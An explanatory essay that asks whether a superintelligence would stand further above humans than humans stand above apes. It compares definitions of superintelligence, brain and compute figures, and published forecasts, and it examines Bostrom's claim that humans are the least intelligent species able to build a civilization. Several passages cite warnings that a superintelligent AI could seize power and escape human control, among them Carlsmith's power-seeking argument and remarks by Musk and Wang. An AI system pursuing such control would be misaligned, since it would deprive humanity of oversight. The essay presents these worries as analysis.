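# Would the gap between superintelligent AI and humans exceed the gap between humans and apes?

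## What the two gaps are

In the literature on advanced artificial intelligence, a superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers often say that such a system would be at least as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. This claim compares the sizes of two gaps in cognitive ability: the human–ape gap, between humans and the other great apes, and the superintelligence gap, between a superintelligence and humans.

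Psychologists can study the human–ape gap in living animals. The gap between superintelligent AI and humans has no fixed size, because the definition of superintelligence sets only a minimum. The first machine to qualify might barely exceed that minimum, while the most capable machine that physics permits might exceed it by a margin nobody can now estimate. The answer may therefore differ between these two machines. It also depends on what "gap" means and on who is compared with whom.

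### Ability, understanding and power

In the plainest sense, each gap is a difference in how well individuals do on tasks, such as how much they remember, how fast they learn and how far ahead they plan. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "more intelligent" in roughly this way, for whatever is better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. This kind of ability has many dimensions, but Carlsmith thinks people can still rank minds by it, much as they can prefer a mansion to a shack although houses differ in many ways. Ranking minds puts them in order without measuring how far apart they are.

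Minds may also differ in what they can understand at all. A pupil might need a week to follow a proof that a mathematician reads in a minute, but a chimpanzee will never follow it. One kind of gap can exist without the other. If people could eventually follow everything a superintelligence worked out, there would be no gap in understanding, even if it beat them badly on every timed test.

Many uses of the comparison concern power over the world instead. The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that predates his book of the same name. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains, not its muscles or teeth. Carlsmith sets out the argument that others build on this. The argument is that intelligence put the fate of chimpanzees in human hands, so people should be as wary of building something cleverer than themselves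 as chimpanzees should have been of building people.

Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. A large difference in ability can last for millions of years without giving the abler animal control over the other. Carlsmith adds that humans have limited control over other species, and that intelligence may not be the best explanation for the control they have. Chimpanzees also didn't steer human evolution, whereas people will shape many aspects of the machines they build. Power depends on too many other things to be a measure of ability, so the question of how large the gaps are is about ability and understanding.

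### Who stands against whom

The gap between humans and apes looks immense if we compare whole societies, but small or even reversed if we compare individuals. Carlsmith notes that a lone human with no schooling, tools or companions would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human civilization, however, has built Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider, while chimpanzee troops have built nothing remotely like them. The human brain is the same in both comparisons. The difference comes from cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that each generation inherits and improves.

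The same problem arises with machines, because we can compare one AI system with one person, or many copies of it with all of humanity and its tools. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. There is roughly no gap between such a system and one median person. But anyone with enough hardware can copy the system exactly, including its memories, and the copies can share what they learn faster than any human team could. The report therefore allows that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

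People with better textbooks and instruments can do more, so the human level that a superintelligence must exceed rises with technology. Genewein and colleagues fix the humans' technology at that of 2010, because otherwise, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by first inventing one and then giving it the task.

A fair comparison measures both gaps between individuals or both between groups. Comparing a civilization with a troop of apes, but one machine with one person, inflates the human–ape gap relative to the other, while comparing one human with one chimpanzee, but a million machines with one human, shrinks it. Carlsmith points out that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, and that machines could also form groups and build technology. This is a reason to answer the question separately for individuals and for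 collectives.

### What counts as superintelligence

An early definition, from the statistician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good was comparing the machine with a person at the top of the human range, the spread of ability from the least to the most able humans. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) also used the best human brains as the comparison. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Wikipedia, defines it as an intellect that far exceeds people's cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The requirement to excel across domains excludes a program such as AlphaGo, which beats everyone at the board game Go but can do nothing else.

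Yudkowsky's 2016 reference entry *Superintelligent* defines a superintelligence as a system that, in every cognitive domain, is either far better than all humans or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. The definition includes optimal performance because some domains leave no room to excel. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a superintelligence could not beat a careful opponent. On this definition, there may be no gap between a superintelligence and humans on some tasks.

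Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence than Good, who compared the machine with one very clever man. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, or hundreds of thousands of working years, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. A machine could meet Good's definition and still fall far short of theirs. Anyone who adopts this DeepMind definition has already assumed much of the gap between superintelligence and humans, and two authors who disagree about the size of that gap may only be using the word "superintelligence" differently.

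Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarize:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system.
- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans, in practice, cannot do at all.

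Bostrom explains the quality form by pointing to the difference between humans and other animals, so it would be circular to cite the quality form as evidence that the animal comparison holds. The speed form raises a different question, since a chimpanzee's mind running a million times faster would presumably get no nearer to algebra. Much of the disagreement is about whether anything is similarly beyond a sped-up human mind. Bostrom thinks that each of the three forms could eventually bring about the others, so they all have the same "indirect reach" even though they are good at different tasks to begin with.

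### The biological figures

The human brain weighs about 1,400 grams and has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* puts it at three times the size of a great ape's brain. *Cerebral torque is human specific and unrelated to brain size* (Xiang, Crow and Roberts, 2019) compared brain scans of 91 humans and 78 chimpanzees and found that the human cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, was 1.57 times as long and as high, and 1.54 times as wide. Multiplying these figures gives a ratio of about 3.8, but this is only a rough guide to volume because it treats the cerebrum as a box. Ratios of 3 to 3.8 imply a chimpanzee brain of about 350 to 450 cubic centimetres.

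The difference in neuron counts is similarly about threefold, and the data don't support much more precision than that. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion neurons for humans, against estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the well-known human figure to a study of four male brains, from which he could infer only that the average lies between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he found, of five elderly women, points to an average between 61 and 73 billion, and no one has explained the difference. Across both ranges, the human average is about 2.2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee estimate. Goriely notes that counts for other species also rest on small samples.

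The ratio is lower in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, where humans have roughly twice as many neurons as other great apes, or about 8 billion more, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*. Total neuron counts are also a poor guide to ability across distantly related species. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total, with 97.5 percent of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

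*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie et al., 2025) estimates that the human and chimpanzee lineages split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Earlier estimates go as far back as 7 or 8 million years. Chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as humans since the split, so they are our cousins and only a stand-in for the common ancestor.

### Multiplying the input

Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. By this crude measure, the gap between them is about half an order of magnitude, since an order of magnitude is a factor of ten and three times three is nearly ten.

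AI developers work with much larger multiples. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A training method that reaches the same result with a third of the computation triples effective compute without new hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending multiplies by about 2.5, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10, though they warn that every factor is uncertain. At that pace, effective compute would triple in less than six months and grow ten-billion-fold in ten years.

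Effective compute and neuron count are different quantities, and neither is a measure of ability. People disagree about how much ability increases when either is multiplied. If returns are logarithmic, multiplying the input by a given factor always adds the same amount of ability. For example, if ten times the compute adds one point on some test, a thousand times adds three points and ten billion times adds ten. If ability instead rose in proportion to effective compute, the ten-billionfold increase in compute over the same decade would also increase ability ten-billionfold. Genewein and colleagues think that steady exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

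The gap between superintelligent AI and humans could be large even if returns to brainpower are logarithmic. Suppose they are, and that the threefold difference in neurons accounts for the entire human–ape gap. Then each further tripling would add another gap of the same size, and a machine with the equivalent of nine times a human's neurons would be two such gaps above us. Both assumptions are open to dispute, especially the one about neurons, because much of the human–ape gap may come from culture.

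### Where the views divide

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least for collectives of machines. They also think a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. These limits leave a wide range of possible gaps, and five positions on the size of the gap recur.

- The superintelligence gap could be far the larger, because humans are about the least intelligent species that could have built a civilization and because physics leaves enormous room above the human brain.
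- Humans have crossed a threshold that no mind can cross twice: they are what the physicist David Deutsch calls universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, so that a machine could outpace them without ever standing to them as they stand to apes.
- Extra brainpower brings diminishing returns, and even vast increases in computing would buy modest gains in ability.
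- Many tasks have a performance ceiling, a best result that no agent could improve on however intelligent it was, and the best humans are already close to it.
- The two gaps do not fit on any common scale, in which case asking which one is larger has no definite answer.

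## How far above humans published claims put superintelligence

Most published claims about the size of the superintelligence gap either compare it to the gap between humans and an animal or give a number. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines superintelligence, which he calls "AI++", as AI at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. Since a mouse is less intelligent than a chimpanzee, such an AI would be further above people than people are above apes.

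Chalmers also argues that AI++ would arrive. A machine that surpasses people at designing machines could design a better successor, and the successor could do the same. Enough generations would produce a gap of any size, unless the gains shrank or something stopped the process. This argument doesn't depend on the comparison with a mouse and would work equally well with a dog or a lizard. So Chalmers argues that a very large gap would open, but he stipulates its size.

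Others have picked different animals. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, looked ahead to a time "when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans", as quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*. In podcast interviews in 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested asking a chicken what life is like for a species that isn't the most intelligent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared people trying to control a superintelligence to squirrels trying to control people. Both were talking about who would be in charge. Humans have power over chickens and chimpanzees alike, even though chimpanzees are much closer to us in ability, so we can infer little from these comparisons about the size of the gap.

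Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, likened the widening gap between AI and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*. In Sakshi's *ఏఐ మనల్ని చింపాజీలను చేస్తుంది!*, a Telugu account of what appears to be the same interview, he says the gap between AI and humans is much larger than the one between humans and chimpanzees. The difference between the two accounts may come from the translation.

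Some prominent warnings don't quantify the gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of predicting and steering events, wherever there is room to improve on people. A petition against superintelligence from the non-profit Future of Life Institute describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks, as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

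### Multiples of human intelligence

Masayoshi Son, chief executive of SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor and major backer of OpenAI, has given several figures. In 2017 he expected computers to reach 1,000 times the average person's IQ within thirty years (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). In October 2023 he predicted AI ten times as intelligent as all of humanity (Fortune, 2023, *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*). *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial* (Daniel, 2024) gives his figure as 10,000 times smarter than a human.

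Son repeated that last figure to South Korea's president in December 2025. RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025) reports that he also put the difference between a human brain and a goldfish's at 10,000 times, so people would be to AI what goldfish are to people. Six months later he made a more modest claim, telling CNBC that AI would overtake people in 70 to 80 percent of fields within a few years and might be ten times as good as an ordinary person in many of them, according to Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială*. Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner* quotes him speaking in the same interview of models "exponentially smarter than all of us". When a podcast host at the investment firm Blackstone brought up the 10,000-fold figure in October 2026, Son answered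 that AI would become a thousand times smarter, however one defined it, according to 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*.

These figures differ too much to be treated as one forecast. If intelligence could be added across people, ten times the intelligence of all humanity, about eight billion people, would be 80 billion times that of one average person. That is eight million times the figure Son gave eight months later.

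Musk's largest number also refers to total intelligence. According to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*, he told the biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview that he could not see humans staying in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence. 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) dates the recording to 6 August 2026 and the broadcast to 20 October, and reports that he used the chimpanzee comparison again. If only people count as biological intelligence, eight quadrillion machines would reach Musk's figure even if each were only as capable as one person.

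Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Wang expected AI to pull far ahead because models had quickly mastered competition mathematics and because an Anthropic mathematician had used the company's model Claude to produce a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians had not yet verified the proof. Wang concluded that models no longer lacked intelligence, only specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Even if he is right, his reasons support a large lead but not the specific factor of 1,000.

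Two groups of researchers have specified the size of the gap more carefully. In its forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project measures the gap against differences among humans, while Genewein and colleagues measure it against a large organisation of experts.

| Who and when | Size of the gap | Unit | Argued or asserted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, 2010 | At least the distance from the best human to a mouse | An animal | Size stipulated, arrival argued | His own paper |
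| Son, February 2017 | 1,000 times the average human | IQ | Asserted | Pressman |
| Son, October 2023 | Ten times all of humanity | Total intelligence | Asserted | Fortune |
| Son, June 2024 | 10,000 times a human | None given | Asserted | Daniel |
| Son, December 2025 | 10,000 times, like human to goldfish | An animal | Asserted | RTHK |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Twice the best humans' lead over the median professional | Standard deviations | Stipulated | AI Futures Project |
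| Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Beats tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Expert labour and time | Stipulated | Genewein and colleagues |
| Son, June 2026 | Ten times an ordinary person in many fields | Performance | Asserted | Income Magazine |
| Musk, July 2026 | Like human to chimpanzee | An animal | Asserted | Teslarati |
| Musk, October 2026 | A million times all biological intelligence | Total intelligence | Asserted | Semana |
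| Son, October 2026 | 1,000 times a human | None given | Asserted | 华尔街见闻 |
| Wang, November 2026 | 1,000 times humans in every field | None given | Large lead argued, number asserted | Giella |

### Why "10,000 times smarter" has no agreed meaning

IQ scores can't show that one mind is twice as intelligent as another, because the scale has no zero point that means no intelligence. Weight does have a true zero, which is why a ten-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a five-kilogram bag. Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and assign other scores by how rare a performance is, with 15 points for each standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely a group spreads around its average). A score 1,000 times the average would be 100,000, which is 6,660 standard deviations above the average, and no human population could ever be large enough to give that score a meaning.

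Someone who says "10,000 times smarter" may have a different quantity in mind, and the implied gap depends heavily on which one it is.

- If the machine thinks 10,000 times faster, it finishes a year of thought in about 53 minutes. It may still understand nothing that a patient human couldn't.
- If there are 10,000 machines as able as one person, they amount to the staff of a large company, with no gap between individuals.
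- If the machine has 10,000 times the input, such as neurons or computing power, everything depends on the returns. If each tripling adds another human–ape gap, 10,000 times the input is worth more than eight such gaps, because tripling something eight times multiplies it by 6,561.

The same phrase can therefore describe no gap between individuals or one eight times as large as the human–ape gap. On the third reading, a factor of 10,000 is unremarkable, because developers would reach it in four years at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

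Musk predicted in *The Economist* that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. RTVI asked two specialists about this prediction in *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»*. Alexey Lukatsky, a security consultant, objected that nobody knows how to calculate that sum. He thought it more careful to say that by the early 2030s AI may surpass almost any individual on a very wide range of intellectual tasks. The AI researcher Sergey Karelov agreed that no formal estimate was possible, but thought the meaning clear enough without one: AI would do things that no one on Earth could do, alone or together.

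On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far machines may exceed people, but did not say where the first limit should be. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. Developers can calculate this for any language model, which makes it more definite than Son's figures. But a chimpanzee can't take the test, so we can't use perplexity to compare the two gaps.

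### A lead measured in human ranges

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, counts a system as a superintelligence if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, it exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

The group's notes explain how to measure these gaps. Imagine an unlimited supply of people, as if we could draw them from parallel Earths. Find what share of them the AI system would beat at a task, then convert that share into standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. If *s* is the number of standard deviations, the requirement is:

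*s*(superintelligence) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)]

The median professional is at zero on this scale, so the superintelligence has to be three times as far above the median as the best human, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the best human is one in a million, which is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. The superintelligence would then have to be about 14.3 above it. A person that far up would appear about once in 5 × 10⁴⁵ people, which is why the definition has to use imaginary Earths.

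The "median professional" is imaginary too. The group means the median person among everyone who took the SATs, the American university entrance tests, if all of them had trained professionally for the task. The bar therefore doesn't depend on how many people work in a profession or how good they are.

Whether such a system would be further above us than we are above apes depends on how wide the human range is relative to the gap between humans and apes. Call the best human's lead over the median professional one unit, which puts the superintelligence two units above the best human. If humans are ten units above chimpanzees, a system could qualify as superintelligent with a lead over the best human only a fifth as large as the human–ape gap. If humans are only one unit above chimpanzees, the superintelligence's lead is twice the human–ape gap. The two gaps are equal when humans are two units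 above chimpanzees, or three if we measure the superintelligence's lead from the median professional.

Yudkowsky's diagram, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side and the chimpanzee well below them, implies a human–ape gap of many units. If that picture is right, a system that only just met this definition would exceed humans by much less than humans exceed apes. But the definition sets a minimum, and in the model, AI can keep improving towards whatever limits intelligence has.

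There is also no obvious way to place a chimpanzee on this scale. On any task that needs language, a chimpanzee would score below practically everyone. Estimating how rare such a low score is among humans would mostly mean counting people with severe injuries or illnesses, which has little to do with the ordinary variation the bell curve describes. The ten units and the one unit are therefore only illustrations.

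### Beating a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with a group of tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. If the group has 30,000 experts, a superintelligence has to outdo 300,000 years of expert work in a year or less.

This definition sets a different kind of requirement from the AI Futures definition, though it sounds far more demanding. Since many instances can count as one superintelligence, some 30,000 copies of an expert-level system, each running ten times as fast as a person, could do the same amount of work in the same time. They would need some further advantage to win reliably, and better coordination might be enough. No single copy would have to understand anything that a human expert couldn't. The definition therefore implies a huge gap in output between the machine and human collectives, but almost nothing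 about the gap between individuals.

A similar test for apes would set one human against tens of thousands of chimpanzees. The human would win at long division against any number of chimpanzees, however long they had. The DeepMind definition only requires a system to beat a group of a certain size within a certain period, so a system could meet it and still lose to a million experts, or to the same experts given a century. In this respect, its lead over people could be smaller than people's lead over apes. The comparison favors the human, though, because the human learned long division from other people.

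The physicist Max Tegmark went further, telling CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count" as superintelligence. He gave this as an example and did not say that every superintelligence must be so capable.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", which a system meets if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. This is much closer to the gap between humans and apes, since a team of physicists would gain nothing from the ideas of a thousand chimpanzees. Genewein and colleagues reject this definition partly because people might keep amplifying their own abilities with AI, which could make it much harder to meet. They also consider the name misleading, because even a machine that needed no help with its thinking would need people to direct it towards results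 they find worthwhile. Without this stricter requirement, a system could count as superintelligent even if people could still help it.

### Expert surveys on the step beyond human level

Surveys have asked how soon machines would greatly surpass people after matching them, but not by how much. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that received 170 responses from about 550 invitations. It asked respondents to assume that a machine could already do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to estimate the chance that machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty.

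The second figure depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and their median for thirty years was 90 percent. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and the 29 who answered gave medians of 5 percent for two years and 50 percent for thirty.

In its 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of reaching human level. The median answer was 60 percent. "Vastly" doesn't specify how much better, so one respondent may have pictured a machine that beats the best surgeon as clearly as the best surgeon beats an average one, while another may have pictured David Chalmers's comparison, a machine as far beyond the most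 intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project avoid this ambiguity because they use the project's own definition. But they start from a different point, when AI can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, which may happen before it matches people at everything else. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30 percent chance that superintelligence follows within one year of that point and a 60 percent chance that it follows within three. With his settings, the project's model gave 26 and 43 percent. He raised both figures, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In some of the simulations, rapid self-improvement stalls before AI reaches superintelligence, and getting there takes more computing power.

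## The claim that humans are the least intelligent species able to build a civilization

Bostrom is one of the few people to estimate the size of the superintelligence gap from where humans stand in the range of possible intelligence. He writes in his 2014 book that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they fill that role only because they got there first. If he is right, human intelligence is a poor guide to the upper limit of intelligence.

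The remark comes in a passage about improving people, not machines. *SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, summarizes the passage as saying that genetic techniques might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. One technique would "spell-check" a genome by removing the mutations that everyone carries. If some of those mutations slightly impair the brain, removing them could produce people cleverer than anyone now alive. This is a reason, independent of the history of civilization, to think humans fall short of the biological maximum.

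*Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay from 2011, made a related argument before the book did. It describes human intelligence as an accidental marker rather than a natural plateau, because it reflects limits such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull fits through a primate's birth canal. By contrast, Miles recounts in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, an essay for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, that Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both puzzled over why humans were so much more intelligent than natural selection seemed to allow. If early humans were more intelligent than survival required, they may have been well above the minimum for civilization long before they built one.

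### The argument and its arithmetic

The reasoning behind Bostrom's claim has four steps:

1. Evolution raised intelligence gradually.
2. A species needs some minimum of intelligence to start a technological civilization.
3. The first species to reach the minimum starts one soon afterwards.
4. Culture then changes so much faster than genes that biology has no time to add much.

Humans should therefore be only a little above the minimum. How little depends on three quantities:

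excess over the minimum = *d* + *r* × *t*

Here *d* is how far the last evolutionary step overshot the minimum, *r* is the rate at which evolution has added intelligence since then, and *t* is the time that has passed.

We can roughly estimate *r* from the human–ape gap. Suppose the common ancestor was about as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and the whole gap grew at a steady pace over the roughly six million years since the two lineages split. Then 300,000 years of evolution would add about 5 percent of the gap. Most of the brain growth in human ancestors happened in roughly the last two million years, so the table also gives the result if the whole gap opened in that time.

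| Milestone | Approximate years ago | Gain since then, if the gap took 6 million years | Gain since then, if it took 2 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor with Neanderthals | 600,000 | 10% of the gap | 30% of the gap |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* fossils | 300,000 | 5% | 15% |
| Behavioural modernity, on an older dating | 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| First farming | 12,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
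| First writing | 5,300 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Modern science | 400 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the gap on a scale that can be divided this way. They also treat the whole gap as genetic. If much of it is cultural, the genetic gains were even smaller. But the percentages show that humans are still close to the minimum, relative to the human–ape gap, if our ancestors crossed it at any time since the first *Homo sapiens* and didn't overshoot it by much.

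### Small steps or a single jump

The case for gradual evolution covers only part of the path to human intelligence. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an online essay on how easily intelligence evolves, sets aside the great apes because close relatives of an intelligent species tend to be intelligent anyway. Dolphins are better evidence because their last common ancestor with humans was a small mammal that lived among the dinosaurs. Octopuses are better still, since the ancestor we share with them was probably less than a centimetre long and had a very simple brain. Intelligence increased separately in all these lineages, so the essay concludes that evolution reaches the level of a dolphin fairly easily. It leaves open how hard the step from dolphin to human was.

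That last step is the one that matters for Bostrom's claim. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) describes a continuum, in which the basic mental tools existed before humans did and species differ mostly in how far they have developed them. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* also allows for a quantitative difference, since a flattened human cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper and a chimpanzee's only one. But it argues that size is not enough to explain human intelligence, and that some specialization, such as the one for language, brought a leap in cleverness and foresight. Miles also believes in a discontinuity. He follows the biologist John Maynard Smith, who ranked human language among eight major transitions in the history of life, alongside the origin of sexual reproduction.

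A leap would make *d* large, and humans could then have landed well above the minimum. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay about how far AI might surpass people, replies that humans probably have a primitive version of whatever gave them their advantage, language included, because with a better version they would have taken off earlier. This is plausible for a new ability that evolution had little time to refine. But as a defence of Bostrom's claim, it is close to circular, because it assumes that a better version would have led to civilization sooner.

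### Other things a civilization needs

Bostrom's claim also requires that intelligence was the last condition for civilization to be met. Commenters on *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* point out that dolphins have no limb for fine work, and that octopuses die after mating, so they cannot teach their young. A dolphin could be much more intelligent than a human and still be unable to smelt iron. So even if humans are near the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilization, that is the minimum for a long-lived, sociable animal with hands.

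The same applies to our own ancestors. If they had lacked only intelligence, they would have started a civilization as soon as they were intelligent enough. If they also had to wait for something else, such as a better climate or a larger population, then *t* is longer and they had time to evolve beyond the minimum intelligence required.

### Some 300,000 years without cities

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and the first cities appeared less than 6,000 years ago. The species therefore had no cities for about 98 percent of its history. This could support Bostrom's claim, if taking so long means that humans were barely able to build a civilization, but the delay could also have had a cause other than a lack of intelligence.

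The dates when farming began favour the second reading. Beginning about 12,000 years ago, people took up farming independently in ten or so regions, within several thousand years of one another. These regions included the Middle East and the Americas, even though rising seas had by then covered the land bridge between Asia and Alaska. Genes for greater intelligence are unlikely to have spread through all these separated populations at about the same time. Their common ancestors, tens of thousands of years earlier, were probably already intelligent enough to farm, and the end of the last ice age gave their descendants warmer, more stable growing seasons.

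Climate can't be the whole explanation. The Earth was also warm between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed, and archaeologists have found no farms from that time. Perhaps there were too few people, or they hadn't yet accumulated the tools and knowledge that farming needs. Or perhaps they couldn't farm until their brains had evolved for another 100,000 years.

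The date when people began to behave like us might help decide between these, but it is uncertain. *The Emergence of Intelligence* says that people looked like us from 200,000 years ago but acted like us only from about 50,000 years ago, in a "creative explosion". The Moroccan fossils have since pushed the first date back. The second now seems less clear-cut, because archaeologists have found engraved pigment in South Africa that is more than 70,000 years old. Even a sudden change in behaviour needn't reflect a change in brains. In the last few centuries, people went from sailing ships to spacecraft without any comparable change in their genes.

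So the long delay is weak evidence for Bostrom's claim by itself. A species with the bare minimum of intelligence would be slow to build cities, but so would a more intelligent one with a small population in a bad climate. The slowness of evolution does support the claim. Even if people had been intelligent enough for civilization throughout those 300,000 years, the table suggests that their intelligence would have risen by only 5 to 15 percent of the human–ape gap in that time.

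### Culture outruns biology

The speed of cultural change is the best supported part of the argument. By Bostrom's figures, early humans took about a million years to increase their productive capacity enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same increase took two centuries, and today the world economy grows by that much every ninety minutes. These figures exaggerate the acceleration somewhat, since a large economy adds any fixed amount sooner than a small one growing at the same percentage rate. Even so, culture has changed far faster than human biology, which has had only about 500 generations to evolve in the 12,000 years since the first farms.

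*SRG 4* notes that scores on intelligence tests also rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic evolution to explain. Researchers dispute how much of this was due to nutrition, smaller families or less exposure to lead. If the scores reflect a real gain in ability, educated and well-fed people today may be further above the minimum needed to build a civilization than their genes alone would put them. Bostrom's claim is therefore best read as being about inborn ability.

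### Neanderthals and other large-brained relatives

Neanderthals were another candidate to build a civilization. Their brains were at least as large as ours on average, and they died out only about 40,000 years ago. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes a debate over whether modern humans drove them to extinction. If modern humans did, they may have prevented Earth from having two species with human-like intelligence at once.

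Neanderthals never built a city, but that is very weak evidence that they weren't quite intelligent enough to build a civilization. *Homo sapiens* also built no cities while Neanderthals were alive, and farming began almost 30,000 years after Neanderthals died out.

If Neanderthals were instead intelligent enough, either both species crossed the minimum separately or their common ancestor had already crossed it, perhaps 600,000 years ago. On the table's assumptions, humans could then be above the minimum by 10 to 30 percent of the gap between humans and apes. *Homo heidelbergensis*, which some researchers take to be that ancestor, had a brain of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, not far below the modern average of 1,350. The earlier the crossing, the weaker Bostrom's claim. "The stupidest possible" would be too strong if a species with somewhat smaller brains could have built a civilization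 given another few hundred thousand years of good luck, but no one can test this.

### What being near the minimum implies

By Bostrom's argument, the fact that no known animal is cleverer than humans does not show that humans are near the top of the range of possible minds, though people often assume it does. The first species to build a civilization on a planet will find no cleverer species there, even if much cleverer ones are possible, because it started before any could evolve.

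The blog Technically Exists (2018) goes further and argues that the maximum must be much higher, because the lowest intelligence that permits civilization is unlikely to be the highest that physics permits. That premise is reasonable, since the two limits have no obvious connection and it would be a coincidence if they were the same. But it only gives us reason to think that the maximum is somewhat higher than our intelligence, not that it is much higher. Similarly, the first animals to walk on land were presumably about as bad at walking as a land animal can be, but we couldn't have worked out from this how fast a cheetah would run.

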